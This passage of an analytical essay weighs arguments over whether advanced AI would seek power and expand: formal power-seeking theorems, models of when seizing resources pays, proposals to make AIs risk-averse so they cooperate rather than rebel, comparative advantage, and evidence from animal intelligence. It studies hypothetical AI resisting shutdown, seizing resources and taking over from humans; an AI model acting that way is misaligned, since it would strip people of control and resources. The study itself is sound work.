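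But an agent's values in new situations are not random either. A person who has learned not to rob people probably doesn't need to be taught separately not to blackmail them. If AI systems generalise in a similar way, a system that learned to accept correction in thousands of situations might accept shutdown in one it had never met. If they generalise differently, it might not, and we cannot work out from the mathematics how they will generalise. *The Veto Variable* calls it an open empirical question whether the most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable. It also cites a warning from Turner, the lead author of the original theorems, that a trained system does not necessarily try to maximise the reward used to train it.

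Thorstad discusses an agent that learned in training to open chests with keys. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Its goal was wrong, but it was close to the intended one, not a random rearrangement of every value it could have had. This counts against using random goals as a model of bad training.

The agent's mistake was to collect keys, which are a resource, for their own sake because they had been useful during training. If training on many tasks can make systems seek money or computing power in the same way, their goals might favour power more often than random goals do. One simple agent in one game is weak evidence for this, but the possibility means that the theorems do not set an upper limit on the danger.

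Thorstad expects more capable systems to avoid such crude errors. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model by then far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up its research. The refusal shows that the model recognised the moral problem, which counters the idea that a superintelligence would be too stupid to understand what its makers meant. It is not much evidence about what an agent would do if it had the means to act and its goal was at stake. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect even a dangerous AI to answer ethical questions well.

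A system can also have slightly wrong goals without being dangerous. In Thorstad's example, an AI slightly overvalues humans drinking green tea. Such an AI is misaligned, but it would not overthrow a government to sell more tea if it also cared about the people it would harm. A flawed goal leads to catastrophe only if the AI gives far too little weight to human control, or values something else so much that nothing outweighs it. But Tarsney notes that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will tend to seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Critics of the theorems have shown that nobody can derive such a figure from the mathematics alone, but they haven't shown that the true figure is low.

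### Taking resources region by region

The earliest of these models, from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, is the most relevant to expansion. It divides the universe into regions, and an agent moves resources between them. The agent's total utility is the sum of the values it places on each region's state over time. Thorstad states the paper's three theorems using the idea of a "cheap lunch", a way of using a region that always returns the resources the agent puts in and sometimes yields more.

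If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it loses nothing by acting there in ways that yield more resources than they use. If the extra resources would also do some good elsewhere, every optimal plan takes resources from the region in some way. If the agent does care about the region, but by at most some amount c, it will still take the resources whenever the gain elsewhere is greater than c.

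Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits, each of which is a 1 (unspent), a 0 (spent) or an X (disordered). Burning a 1 turns it into an X and releases a unit of energy, and turning a 0 into a 1 uses a unit. Suppose the agent values each 1 at one point in the region where humans live and three points in a distant region full of 0s. Each time it burns a 1 in the human region and uses the energy to restore a 0 in the distant one, it loses one point and gains three. It will go on until it runs out of 1s to burn or 0s to restore.

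If a 1 is instead worth 5 in the human region, the agent will burn bits elsewhere to fill that region with 1s. This is better for the humans only if they also value 1s. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the model, concludes that powerful agents would leave humans alone only if they valued the state of the regions where humans live, and would trade with others only as long as trade brought them more than taking things by force.

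This model comes closer to describing a takeover than the theorems about options do. It explains how an agent might strip a region it mildly likes of its resources, without any hostility towards the people there. Thorstad replies that the designers choose how much the agent values each region, and could give the human region a high value or forbid certain trade-offs. People make similar trade-offs all the time, and moral philosophers have proposed many ways to rule out the worst ones. Nothing in the model implies that the human region will get a low value, so the model alone is not enough to predict a catastrophe. Its agent also values the thousandth 1 in a region as much as the first, whereas many goals have diminishing returns.

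The theorems refute the idea that only an evolved creature could have reasons to protect itself or gather resources. But they don't support the claim that takeover is inevitable, since even in the simplest case a quarter of the possible goals make it best for the robot to turn left and be switched off. They support expecting agents to seek power by default if nobody has shaped their goals and power is available on good terms. How well this describes trained AI systems depends on what training does to their goals, which has to be tested by experiment. The condition about good terms also matters, because a "cheap lunch" by definition never uses up more than it returns, while outside the model resources may be far away, hard to use or already held by someone who will fight to keep them.

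## When expansion costs more than it gains

A seized factory needs guards, electricity and repairs, and its former owners may try to get it back. An agent that values resources therefore has to consider whether the next factory is worth seizing. That depends on how much it benefits from having more when it already has a lot, and on how much labor and material it needs to keep control.

### Where an agent would stop

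Suppose an agent holds an amount of territory x and pays c per unit to keep it. Each extra unit helps, but less than the one before, so let the total benefit be a × ln(1 + x), where ln is the natural logarithm and a measures how much the agent has to gain. The territory is then worth

a × ln(1 + x) − c × x

At any point, a little more territory adds benefit at a rate of a/(1 + x) and cost at a rate of c. The agent should expand until the two are equal, which happens at

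x = a/c − 1

With a = 10 and c = 2, it stops at 4 units. A fifth would add about 1.8 in benefit and cost 2.

Now suppose each unit is worth 3 to the agent, however many it already has. The agent gains 1 from every unit after costs, so it never stops expanding. Bostrom's paperclip maker is like this, since its thousandth factory makes as many paperclips as its first.

Diminishing returns don't guarantee that an agent will leave anything for others. If better technology cut the first agent's cost from 2 to 0.01, it would want 999 units, so in a world of 500 units it would take everything. The second agent doesn't always expand without limit, either. If the cost of keeping a unit started at 2 and rose by 0.1 with each one added, the agent would stop at about 10 units. People who disagree about how far an AI system would spread may therefore disagree about its goals, the cost of control, or both.

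The economist Joshua Gans built a fuller model of the paperclip maker in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In his model, the AI uses resources to become powerful enough to take what people own, starting with the weakest. If each increase in power always brings in more resources than it requires, the AI ends up with everything. But it begins with no power and can use only what it has already taken for each further step. An AI that has taken 5 units from weak owners can't use 8 to overcome the next one, even if that owner has 100.

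### What makes control expensive

Distant territory needs supplies and protection. These needs may not grow as fast as the territory's area, because a square twice as wide has four times the area but only twice the border. Self-copying machines like Bostrom's probes would also need few supplies from home.

Communication delay is harder to avoid. As *On eating the sun* notes, the Sun is 8 light-minutes from Earth, but the next-nearest star is about 4.25 light-years away. A colony there that asked for instructions would wait about eight and a half years for a reply, so it would have to make most decisions itself, including how to respond to an attack.

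It therefore matters whether the colony still wants what its founder wants. Omohundro expected an agent's copies to share its goal, which is true of exact copies at first. But a copy that keeps learning in different surroundings might come to want something else, and could then become its founder's rival.

Gans thinks this problem could stop a paperclip AI from expanding at all. Suppose it can become more powerful only by switching on a second AI that specialises in gaining power. The second AI would be stronger and have a different goal, so the paperclip AI would face the same problem its human makers had with it. It would expect to lose its resources and make no paperclips, so it would leave the specialist switched off. Telling the specialist to hand over what it took might not help, because the specialist could never be certain it had enough power to finish the job.

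Salib (2026) makes a related argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* about the risk an AI runs in creating stronger successors. However, Salib warns that AI systems could do as much damage as a nuclear war or pandemic without improving themselves. Gans accepts that the conclusion fails if an AI can become more powerful while keeping its original goals. The argument is therefore most convincing for an AI that knows no more than people do about how to control other AI systems.

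Other agents may also fight back. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the more a paperclip maker threatens other agents' welfare, the more reason they have to stop it, until their combined interest in stopping it outweighs its interest in continuing. But they may be unable to stop it, just as passenger pigeons were unable to stop the humans who hunted them to extinction. Retaliation makes expansion less worthwhile only if the victims can harm the expanding agent.

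### Fighting or sharing

An agent that wants what others have may be able to make a deal with them. Suppose it has a 70 per cent chance of winning everything in a war and will otherwise end up with nothing. The other side offers it a certain 60 per cent. If the value of resources is proportional to their amount, war is worth 0.7 and the deal 0.6, so the agent fights. If their value follows the square root of their amount, war is still worth 0.7, but the deal is now worth

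√0.6 ≈ 0.77

and the agent accepts. It would in fact accept any share above 49 per cent, because √0.49 = 0.7. If its chance of winning rose to 99 per cent, though, it would demand about 98 per cent of everything. Diminishing value makes an agent cautious about losing, which matters little to an agent that is almost sure to win.

Anna Salamon described a similar choice in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a 2011 talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. She considered AI systems that want copies of some genome, up to a certain number. If a trillionth of the universe has room for them all, the AI will prefer that trillionth for certain to a 10 per cent chance of the whole universe. If it needs the whole universe, it will take the gamble. An AI that wants vastly more copies than the universe could hold might be cautious again, because its best hope could be that undiscovered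 physics gives access to far more resources, and ten times the resources would not make its physics experiments ten times as good.

Forethought, a research group, proposes training AI systems to be cautious. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) gives an example in which wealth of w dollars is worth

1 − e^(−0.01w)

This can never exceed 1, so even the whole universe is worth only 1 to the AI. Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success, and that if it cooperates, there is a 51 per cent chance that humans will pay what they promised. It will cooperate if

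0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01w)) > 0.5

An offer of $394, which the essay converts to a wage of about 10 cents a day, is enough. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would want more than half the universe, even if it were certain that humans would hand it over.

No offer would work if the AI thought a rebellion was more likely to succeed than humans were to keep their promise. Salamon recognized the same limit. *Risk-Averse AIs* responds that weaker AI systems will come first and could help make the stronger ones safe. It also acknowledges that an AI trained to be careful with small bets might not be careful when it has a chance to take over the world.

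Experimental results are somewhat encouraging. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that training could make fairly small language models more cautious in situations unlike those they had trained on. It does not establish whether people could get such a model to cooperate by paying it. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested existing models by asking them to choose between a sure payment and an even chance of a larger or smaller one. Claude Opus 5 valued an even chance of $5 million or $15 million at about $8.5 million, 15 per cent below the average payment. When the average payment was $10, the discount was about 5 per cent.

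But newer OpenAI models came closer than older ones to valuing bets at their average payoff, and GPT-5.6 Sol was almost exactly risk-neutral when the bets were in game tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that choices between hypothetical bets may not predict how a model acts as an agent.

### Taxing people instead of robbing them

An AI might also leave people something because it wants them to keep working. Imagine one so strong that nobody can punish it. If it takes everything people have, it gets 100 this year but only 10 in each later year, because people who expect to lose everything produce little. If it takes a tax that leaves them a reason to work, it gets 40 every year. Let δ be how much the AI values next year's income compared with this year's. The two plans are then worth:

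- **Robbery:** 100 + 10δ/(1 − δ)
- **Tax:** 40/(1 − δ)

The tax is better if δ is above 2/3. Thompson (2025) uses a model of this kind in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* and expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. Thompson thinks people would lose everything only if the AI cared little about the future and they could neither punish it nor move to a rival AI's territory.

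This argument counts against extermination but not against takeover. People who paid whatever tax an AI demanded, with no way to refuse or leave, would no longer decide what happened to them. The model also assumes that human work remains valuable, which Thompson defends with the theory of comparative advantage.

### When comparative advantage protects the weak

A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less of something else to do it than a trading partner would. This can be true even if the partner is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 designs or make 20 repairs, while a person can produce 1 design or make 2 repairs. For each repair, the AI gives up 5 designs, while the person gives up only half a design.

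If they trade 2 designs for each repair, both gain. In an hour, the person makes 2 repairs and receives 4 designs, instead of producing 1. The AI gives up 4 designs for those repairs, instead of the 10 it could have produced in the time it would need to make them itself.

This is a good reason to expect trade between parties that can't rob each other, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker one will do well. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* points out that the theory doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains. At a price of 0.6 designs per repair, the person would still gain slightly but might not earn enough to live on.

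The person may also use more resources than the work is worth. In this example, an hour of human repairs can never be worth more than 10 designs to the AI. If the AI could produce 12 designs with the land and energy that keep the person alive, it would gain by taking those resources and doing the repairs itself. Horses were in a similar position. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that there are far fewer horses now than before the car, although people still keep some for entertainment. *AGI will not make labor worthless* replies that humans and AI systems are different enough to keep specialising and trading, but admits that this is not a mathematical deduction.

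A more basic limitation is that the theory of comparative advantage compares trade with being left alone. It doesn't rule out that one side could do better still by killing the other and taking its property, as *Comparative advantage and AI* explains. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* also argues that the conditions for mutual benefit probably would not hold with a superintelligence. European colonists traded with Native Americans for centuries and took most of their land anyway. According to *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with people who already have some protection, but does not provide that protection.

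### Cooperating, avoiding and ignoring

Some people are more hopeful because powerful creatures rarely try to destroy weaker ones. Humans protect bees because bees pollinate crops. Swimmers usually avoid jellyfish, and most people never think about plankton. Rival gangs often divide up a city because a war would do both of them too much harm, and desperate people can do a surprising amount of damage. By this argument, even an AI with the wrong goals would be more likely to cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them than to try to wipe them out.

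People who argue that an AI can lose more than it gains by expanding don't think greater intelligence changes this. An AI that could easily seize every power station might just as easily invent a better source of energy, or find new ways for humans to be useful to it. If greater ability makes both conquest and peace easier, they see no reason to expect more conquest.

Better technology can make conquest a better choice than avoidance, even if it reduces the resources needed for both by the same proportion. Suppose a territory is worth 10 units of resources to an agent, conquering it uses 12, and avoiding its owners uses 1. Conquest loses 2 and avoidance loses 1, so the agent stays away. If better technology cuts the resources needed for each to a tenth, conquest gains 8.8, while avoidance still loses 0.1. If the territory were worth nothing, avoidance would be better in both cases. Humans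 mostly leave jellyfish alone because jellyfish have little that humans want, but people occupy land and use energy that an advanced AI could use for computers.

Counting peaceful relationships between species is also misleading, because the count leaves out species that others have wiped out. And an AI that merely ignored people could still starve them by covering farmland with solar panels.

Space is so large that an AI might not need the earth. Our planet receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an agent that captured all the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving us our share. If the agent cared nothing for anyone here, even that small loss would be a reason to take our share too. But a very slight concern for humans could be enough for it to leave them their sunlight.

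Even if most AI systems would stop expanding, one that didn't might still take over. Suppose there are ten, each with 4 units of territory. Nine are satisfied, and the tenth grows by 10 per cent a year into land that nobody owns. After 24 years, it has more than the other nine put together. They could combine against it, and would do best to act early. But after ten years, when it has only about 10 units to their 36, it may not have taken anything from them, so they may see no reason to fight.

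## What the history of life shows

Animals differ greatly in intelligence and in how far they have spread, so biology can help test whether more intelligent species spread further. Much of the expansion view's appeal comes from the example of humans, an intelligent species that left Africa and now lives on every continent. But bacteria, which have no brains, live in more places than people do.

### How much of the world humans hold

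One way to compare species is by their total weight. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated how much carbon each group of living things contains:

| Group | Carbon (billions of tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Plants | 450 |
| Bacteria | 70 |
| Fungi | 12 |
| All animals | 2 |
| Fish | 0.7 |
| Livestock | 0.1 |
| Humans | 0.06 |
| Termites | 0.05 |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 |

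By this measure, humans make up about one part in nine thousand of all life and only slightly outweigh termites. The estimate for bacteria could be wrong by a factor of ten, but even a tenth of it is more than a hundred times the figure for humans.

Humans look far more dominant among mammals. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), a study led by Lior Greenspoon, estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and domesticated mammals combined. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals are down to about 60 million, two-thirds of which is whales, seals and other sea mammals, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). Our World in Data's *Just ten species make up almost half the weight* (2025) reports that humans and livestock make up 98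 per cent of land mammals by weight.

Greenspoon's colleagues also compared how much animals move, by multiplying each species' total weight by the distance it travels in a year. Humans move 40 times as much as all wild land mammals, birds and arthropods (insects and their relatives) combined. However, most animal movement happens in the sea. The figures in *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* imply that living things as a whole move about ten times as much as people do, but only roughly as much as the world's cars.

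Neither weight nor movement measures how much a species changes its surroundings. Bar-On and his co-authors cite evidence that the total mass of plants has fallen by about half since civilisation began, mostly through the loss of forest. That is an enormous effect for a species that weighs about as much in total as termites do. But bacteria, which have no intelligence, had a larger effect more than two billion years ago, when they began to fill the air with oxygen.

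Taking over from other living things means controlling what happens to them. People decide how many chickens there will be next year and whether whales survive, but nobody decides the fate of the bacteria under the seabed. Humans have therefore taken over from most large animals but not from life in general. An AI system could likewise take over from humans while leaving most living things much as they are.

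### Whether bigger brains help animals settle in new places

People have released hundreds of species outside their native ranges, so biologists can test whether intelligence helps an animal in a place it did not evolve for. In a 2005 study of more than 600 bird introductions, Daniel Sol and colleagues found that species with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. Large-brained species also tended to be the ones that bird-watchers had seen trying new foods or ways of feeding, which suggests that their brains helped by making their behaviour more flexible.

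In *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (2008), Sol, Bacher and colleagues repeated the test on 66 mammal species. The animals founded a lasting population in 343 of 446 introductions, or 77 per cent. Absolute brain size made no difference, but relative brain size again predicted success, even after the researchers allowed for how many animals people released, how many habitats each species used and how closely the species were related.

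The size of the effect is harder to state because the article does not give the base of its logarithms. In the final model, doubling a species' brain size without changing its body size multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8 if the logarithms are base 10, or about 3.8 if they are natural. This would raise a 77 per cent chance of success to about 86 or 93 per cent. That is a useful advantage, though most introductions succeeded anyway.

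The pattern does not hold everywhere. *Smart Moves* found that larger-brained amphibian and reptile species did better in six of the world's seven main wildlife regions, but smaller-brained species did better in Australasia, perhaps because food there is too scarce to fuel a large brain. Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* reports John Drake's study of 39 introduced fish, whose success depended on parental care and number of young rather than brain size. According to *How to behave when marooned*, brain size also does not predict which of 40 species of crows and ravens have colonised islands, although crows may all be clever enough that the differences between them do not matter.

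These studies also measure something much milder than expansion. Sol and colleagues counted a mammal as successful if it maintained a population of any size on one island or in one state. Humans also chose, transported and released all the animals except the crows, which got there by themselves.

Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, show that a small brain can work just as well as a large one in a difficult place. They examined 1,280 non-migratory bird species. In most of the world, medium-sized brains are the most common. But where winters are harsh and temperatures hard to predict, large and small brains are both unusually common, and medium ones are almost absent.

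Large-brained birds such as ravens survive harsh winters by hiding food and remembering where it is, or by switching to another way of feeding. Grouse have some of the smallest brains for their size of any bird. They eat buds, twigs and conifer needles, which are easy to find even in deep snow but need a large gut to digest. Small-brained birds that live through these winters also have large bodies, which hold heat and fat, and they lay many eggs, so their numbers recover after a bad winter. To explain the gap between small and large brains in these birds, Fristoe and Botero suggest that a medium-sized brain uses energy that could have gone into a gut or eggs without making the bird flexible enough to find better food. They found no such gap among 623 migratory species, most of which leave before the worst weather.

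This is good evidence for the niche view's claim that intelligence is only one way to survive. A raven and a grouse can share a forest for thousands of years without the raven taking it over. But no raven can clear the forest or heat it, so the birds are weak evidence about an agent that could. The missing medium-sized brains also suggest that the benefits of intelligence may not increase steadily as intelligence does. If a little more intelligence is sometimes useless but a lot more is very useful, the performance of slightly cleverer animals is a poor guide to what a much cleverer one could do.

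### What a large brain costs

An adult human's brain is about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses nearly 20 per cent of its energy. *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues, 2016) gives these figures and argues that large brains have a second disadvantage, slow reproduction. The study compared 474 mammal species using path analysis, a statistical method that separates a trait's direct effects from its effects through other traits.

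For a given body size, mammals with larger brains have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and produce smaller litters. Long pregnancies and late weaning both go with a higher risk of extinction today. Once those two traits are accounted for, brain size has no further link to extinction risk across mammals as a whole, though among primates larger brains are also directly linked to higher risk. In an experiment on guppies, small fish bred for either large or small brains, the large-brained lines had 19 per cent fewer offspring than the small-brained ones.

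Fossil studies link larger brains to survival. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 50 mammal species that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago with 291 living ones. The survivors' brains were 53 per cent larger for their body size when the analysis allowed for differences between major groups, and 14 per cent larger when it used the full family tree. Eric Abelson found a similar link in carnivores over the past 40 million years. According to UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, weasel-sized species with twice the brain size had much lower odds of extinction, but among mammals alive today a bigger brain goes with a greater risk.

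Abelson blames humans for the reversal. A flexible animal can often cope with a drought or a new competitor, but flexibility may not save a species that people kill faster than it can breed. This explanation fits modern mammals well but the earlier extinctions less well, since human hunters probably caused many of those too. In either case, whether a large brain protected an animal depended on the threat it faced.

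### Why humans spread

Humans have spread even though a large brain has all these drawbacks. Two explanations for this suggest different things about what a very intelligent machine could do.

The psychologist Steven Pinker set out the first in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), developing an idea of the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Plants and animals protect themselves with poisons, shells, speed and camouflage, which take many generations to evolve. Humans can work out how to get around these defences in an afternoon, by boiling a poisonous root or digging a pit on a deer path, which is too fast for other species to evolve a response. Pinker argues that this kind of reasoning evolved together with language and cooperation, because know-how is worth more to people who can exchange it. *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* describes the same ability as "improvisational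 intelligence", and says its benefits outweighed its drawbacks because it could solve so many different problems.

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich replied in *The Cultural Niche* (2011) that people are not nearly clever enough to survive this way. One of their examples is Sir John Franklin's expedition, which left Britain in 1845 to look for a sea route through the Arctic. Ice trapped its two ships near King William Island, and all the men eventually died, many from hunger and disease. The area had plenty of animals to eat, and Inuit had lived there for centuries. Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Inuit and had about two years to work out how to live there, but they did not know how to hunt seals through the ice or make the right clothes. Half a century later, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, learned from the local Inuit and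 did well.

The comparison is slightly unfair to Franklin's men, because there were more than a hundred of them and even expert hunters might have struggled to feed so many in one place. But similar things happened to other European explorers in places where local people ate well. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich conclude that people depend on knowledge that no individual could work out alone.

An even better example is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide and that people make safe by soaking and toasting it for a long time. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* points out that small amounts of the poison do serious harm over the years, even when nobody can taste it. A clever cook who skipped a step would see no sign of harm, because the food would taste fine and nobody would fall ill that week. People who follow the tradition without understanding it are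 therefore better off than someone who tries to improve it by reasoning. On this account, fairly weak intelligence spread over many people and generations can produce better methods than any genius.

Culture still requires some individual intelligence. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* concludes that learning from others becomes reliable only in a middle range of ability, because animals that know too little have nothing worth copying and those that know a great deal hardly need to copy. How people live together also matters. Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue in *The origins of human cumulative culture* that hunter-gatherers accumulated so much knowledge because they lived with unrelated people and often moved between camps, which let them combine ideas from many people.

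Pinker and his critics agree that shared know-how is essential. Their disagreement about improvisation matters most for an agent in an unfamiliar place. If Pinker is right, a far more intelligent agent might quickly work out how to live almost anywhere. If the manioc example is typical, the agent would also have to wait years for results or learn them from someone who already had them. Intelligence could reduce this dependence, because a chemist can test for cyanide without waiting for anyone to fall ill, but the chemist's methods came from centuries of work by other people.

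### Intelligent but rare

Our species appeared about 300,000 years ago, and its numbers grew from one billion to eight billion in barely two centuries, as *Environmental changes and the emergence of zoonoses* notes. Those two centuries are less than a thousandth of its history. Our World in Data estimates that 100,000 years ago land mammals weighed about 120 million tonnes in total, essentially all of it wild animals. An observer then could have concluded that human intelligence had been at best modestly successful.

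Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and human brains did not become larger in the millennia before it. Instead, the climate, the number of people and their knowledge changed. This supports Chollet's argument that a brain achieves little without a civilisation around it. It also shows that a long period with little visible change can be misleading, because people with the same kind of brain later built cities once conditions allowed.

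Even a few million humans with spears had large effects, however, though together they weighed almost nothing compared with the animals around them. Between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, around half of all large land mammal species died out, including mammoths, and Bar-On and colleagues say that human activity contributed. Our World in Data estimates that land mammals weighed 90 million tonnes in total 10,000 years ago, a quarter less than before. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that people often ignore how uncertain such ancient figures are, but the extinctions are well established.

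### Whether evolution tends to produce intelligence

In *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids* (1964), the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued that humans are the result of a very long series of particular mutations, environments and accidents, and that something else would have evolved if any of them had been different. By "humanoids" he meant any species with intelligence comparable to ours, whether or not it looked human. He thought such a species was very unlikely to arise twice, and that astronomers would expect far too many intelligent aliens if they assumed that intelligence is useful almost everywhere and so evolution should produce technological species many times.

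The biologist Ernst Mayr took a similar position in a 1995 debate with the astronomer Carl Sagan about whether to search for alien radio signals. Mayr estimated that as many as 50 billion species may have lived on earth and noted that only one had developed the intelligence needed for civilisation. By contrast, a survey he had earlier co-written found that eyes had evolved independently at least 40 times. He concluded that natural selection does not generally favour high intelligence.

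Sagan replied that, other things being equal, it is better to be smart than stupid, and that fossils show a general trend towards intelligence. Evolution on another planet could reach the same ability without repeating the steps that led to humans, and there might be many ways to do so.

The studies of brain size show that Sagan's "other things being equal" rarely holds, because a bigger brain usually means fewer young and a need for more food. But Mayr's count of 50 billion species overstates the number of independent chances for high intelligence to evolve, since species share ancestors and most were never a few mutations away from a large brain. The first species to build cities may also stop any other from doing so, as people probably would if chimpanzees began to clear land for farms. Crows, apes and octopuses all solve fairly difficult problems, although their common ancestors probably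 could not. Moderate intelligence therefore seems to evolve quite readily, while technology has appeared only once.

Mayr's argument is also weak evidence of how useful high intelligence is to something that already has it. Natural selection favors a small change only if its immediate benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A radio would help many animals find a mate, yet no animal has evolved one. Engineers can spend years on intermediate versions that are useless in themselves, so people could be able to build human-like intelligence even if it is very rare in nature.

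### What a single case can establish

Humans are the only known species with advanced technology, and they have expanded. Laplace's rule, the formula for a coin that may be biased, shows how little one case can establish. Someone who knew nothing else would start with a probability of 1/2 that such a species expands. After one species that did, the formula gives

(1 + 1)/(1 + 0 + 2) = 2/3

for the next. It would take 18 such species in a row, with no exceptions, to reach 95 per cent.

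The human case gives even less information about how often intelligence evolves. Only an intelligent species can ask the question, so it will always find at least one example, itself, whether the odds are one in ten or one in a trillion. Mayr and Sagan therefore could not have settled their argument by pointing to humans.

A single case also cannot separate the effects of causes that occurred together. Humans have large brains, but they also have hands, language, a long cultural history and desires shaped by natural selection. Their spread supports the expansion view if it happened because they were intelligent, but if it happened because their ancestors wanted food, land and children, it supports the view that selection produces the drive to expand. Intelligence probably made expansion on this scale possible, but the human case cannot show whether an equally intelligent creature without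 those desires would also have expanded.

Some disadvantages of intelligence in animals would not apply to machines. Large brains endanger mammals mainly by slowing their reproduction, whereas a company can copy a trained AI model in minutes, however long it took to train, and the copies don't need time to grow up. Current machines do use more energy than animal brains. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a single advanced AI chip can use dozens of times that. But an animal has to find its own food, while people pay for an AI system's electricity as long as it is useful to them.

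A model that has learned from books starts with much of what human culture has written down, so it is less like Franklin's men than an isolated genius would be. It may still lack skills that people teach by demonstration, and it cannot learn from books what nobody has yet discovered. Like Amundsen, it could ask people who already know, and one copy could pass on what it learned to thousands of others, which would not have to learn it firsthand.

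The long period when humans were rare may be the part of the record that applies least to AI. Early humans had to invent farming, writing and metalworking before they could build anything like a power station. An AI system would begin in a world that already has power stations, ports and laboratories, although people would own them.

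## How far more intelligence brings more control

An AI system that had read everything and could run thousands of copies of itself would still have to use its intelligence to gain control of things that people own. The expansion view assumes that it could do this, and that more intelligence would keep bringing it more control.

### Clever people and powerful people

In a 2022 AI Impacts essay on gaps in the case for AI catastrophe, Katja Grace argued that intelligence may not be an overwhelming advantage. Elephants are far smarter than gnats but do not control them. People with an IQ of 130 seem to earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, but this does not put them in charge. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and an AI system may start with none of them. Grace sees no reason to assume that the more intelligent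 side would gradually overtake a side with more of everything else.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet that human brains are too alike for such comparisons to be very informative, and that answer applies here too. Grace replies that human performance can vary enormously. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst, which may be as large as the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random. But chess ratings also reflect years of practice, so they don't show well how much general intelligence varies.

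Grace's comparison of individuals with societies is more convincing. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean because he benefits from what millions of other people discovered and built. The Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI system somewhat cleverer than any one person would therefore not automatically outdo a whole society.

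Grace allows an exception for problems that are slightly too hard for the best human mind. Adding more people may not help with these, so the first AI system to beat the best human beats everyone at once. There have since been examples in mathematics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, among those that AI agents have solved. It adds that in some cases the people who prompted the agents had no formal training in mathematics.

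An AI system can also run as many copies of itself as its computers allow. Thousands of copies working together are more like a society than a lone genius, so Grace's comparison is less reassuring. However, an AI system's work makes its owner more powerful, rather than the system, if its earnings go to the owner. OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution, and Grace thinks it plausible that people will own AI systems and sell their work.

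Companies also pursue goals, seek influence and do things that no individual could, yet few people expect them to end human control. Grace suggests that the usual argument for AI catastrophe is flawed because it would also imply that companies will cause one. But companies consist of people, who can resign, refuse an order or call the police. An AI system that needed no human staff would not have this restraint.

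### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people worry about intelligence when they should worry about power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can change the planet's climate, because they have better knowledge and tools. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI is another of these tools. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI systems are more intelligent than people who use AI.

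They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but they hope to stop capable systems from becoming powerful, for example by limiting each system's access to what its task requires and by building in automatic shut-offs.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology* (2026), objects that this comparison is rigged, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people who use AI. Teams of a human and a computer once played better chess than a computer alone, but since about 2013 the human has added nothing. The essay also argues that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for power. The most powerful people are rarely the cleverest, but they can hire physicists, and an AI system could hire people too.

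The chess example shows how people could keep formal control while losing the ability to use it well. A player who copies the computer's moves can still stop the game, but has no say in how it goes. Similarly, if a company followed an AI system's advice on investment, hiring and security because nobody there could improve on it, its directors could still reject the advice, but they would find it increasingly hard to know when they should.

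Kapoor and Narayanan are right that capability does not automatically become power. How well people can keep capable AI systems from gaining power depends partly on how far those systems surpass the people who check them. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI's lead to stay small in most areas, because they think many real-world events are partly random and trained people already predict them about as well as possible.

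### What thinking cannot replace

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they change everything, which is why Grace doubts that AI could predict the weather much further ahead than people can. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles at every step, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size E. If the error in the first measurement is e, the forecast lasts for

n = log₂(E/e)

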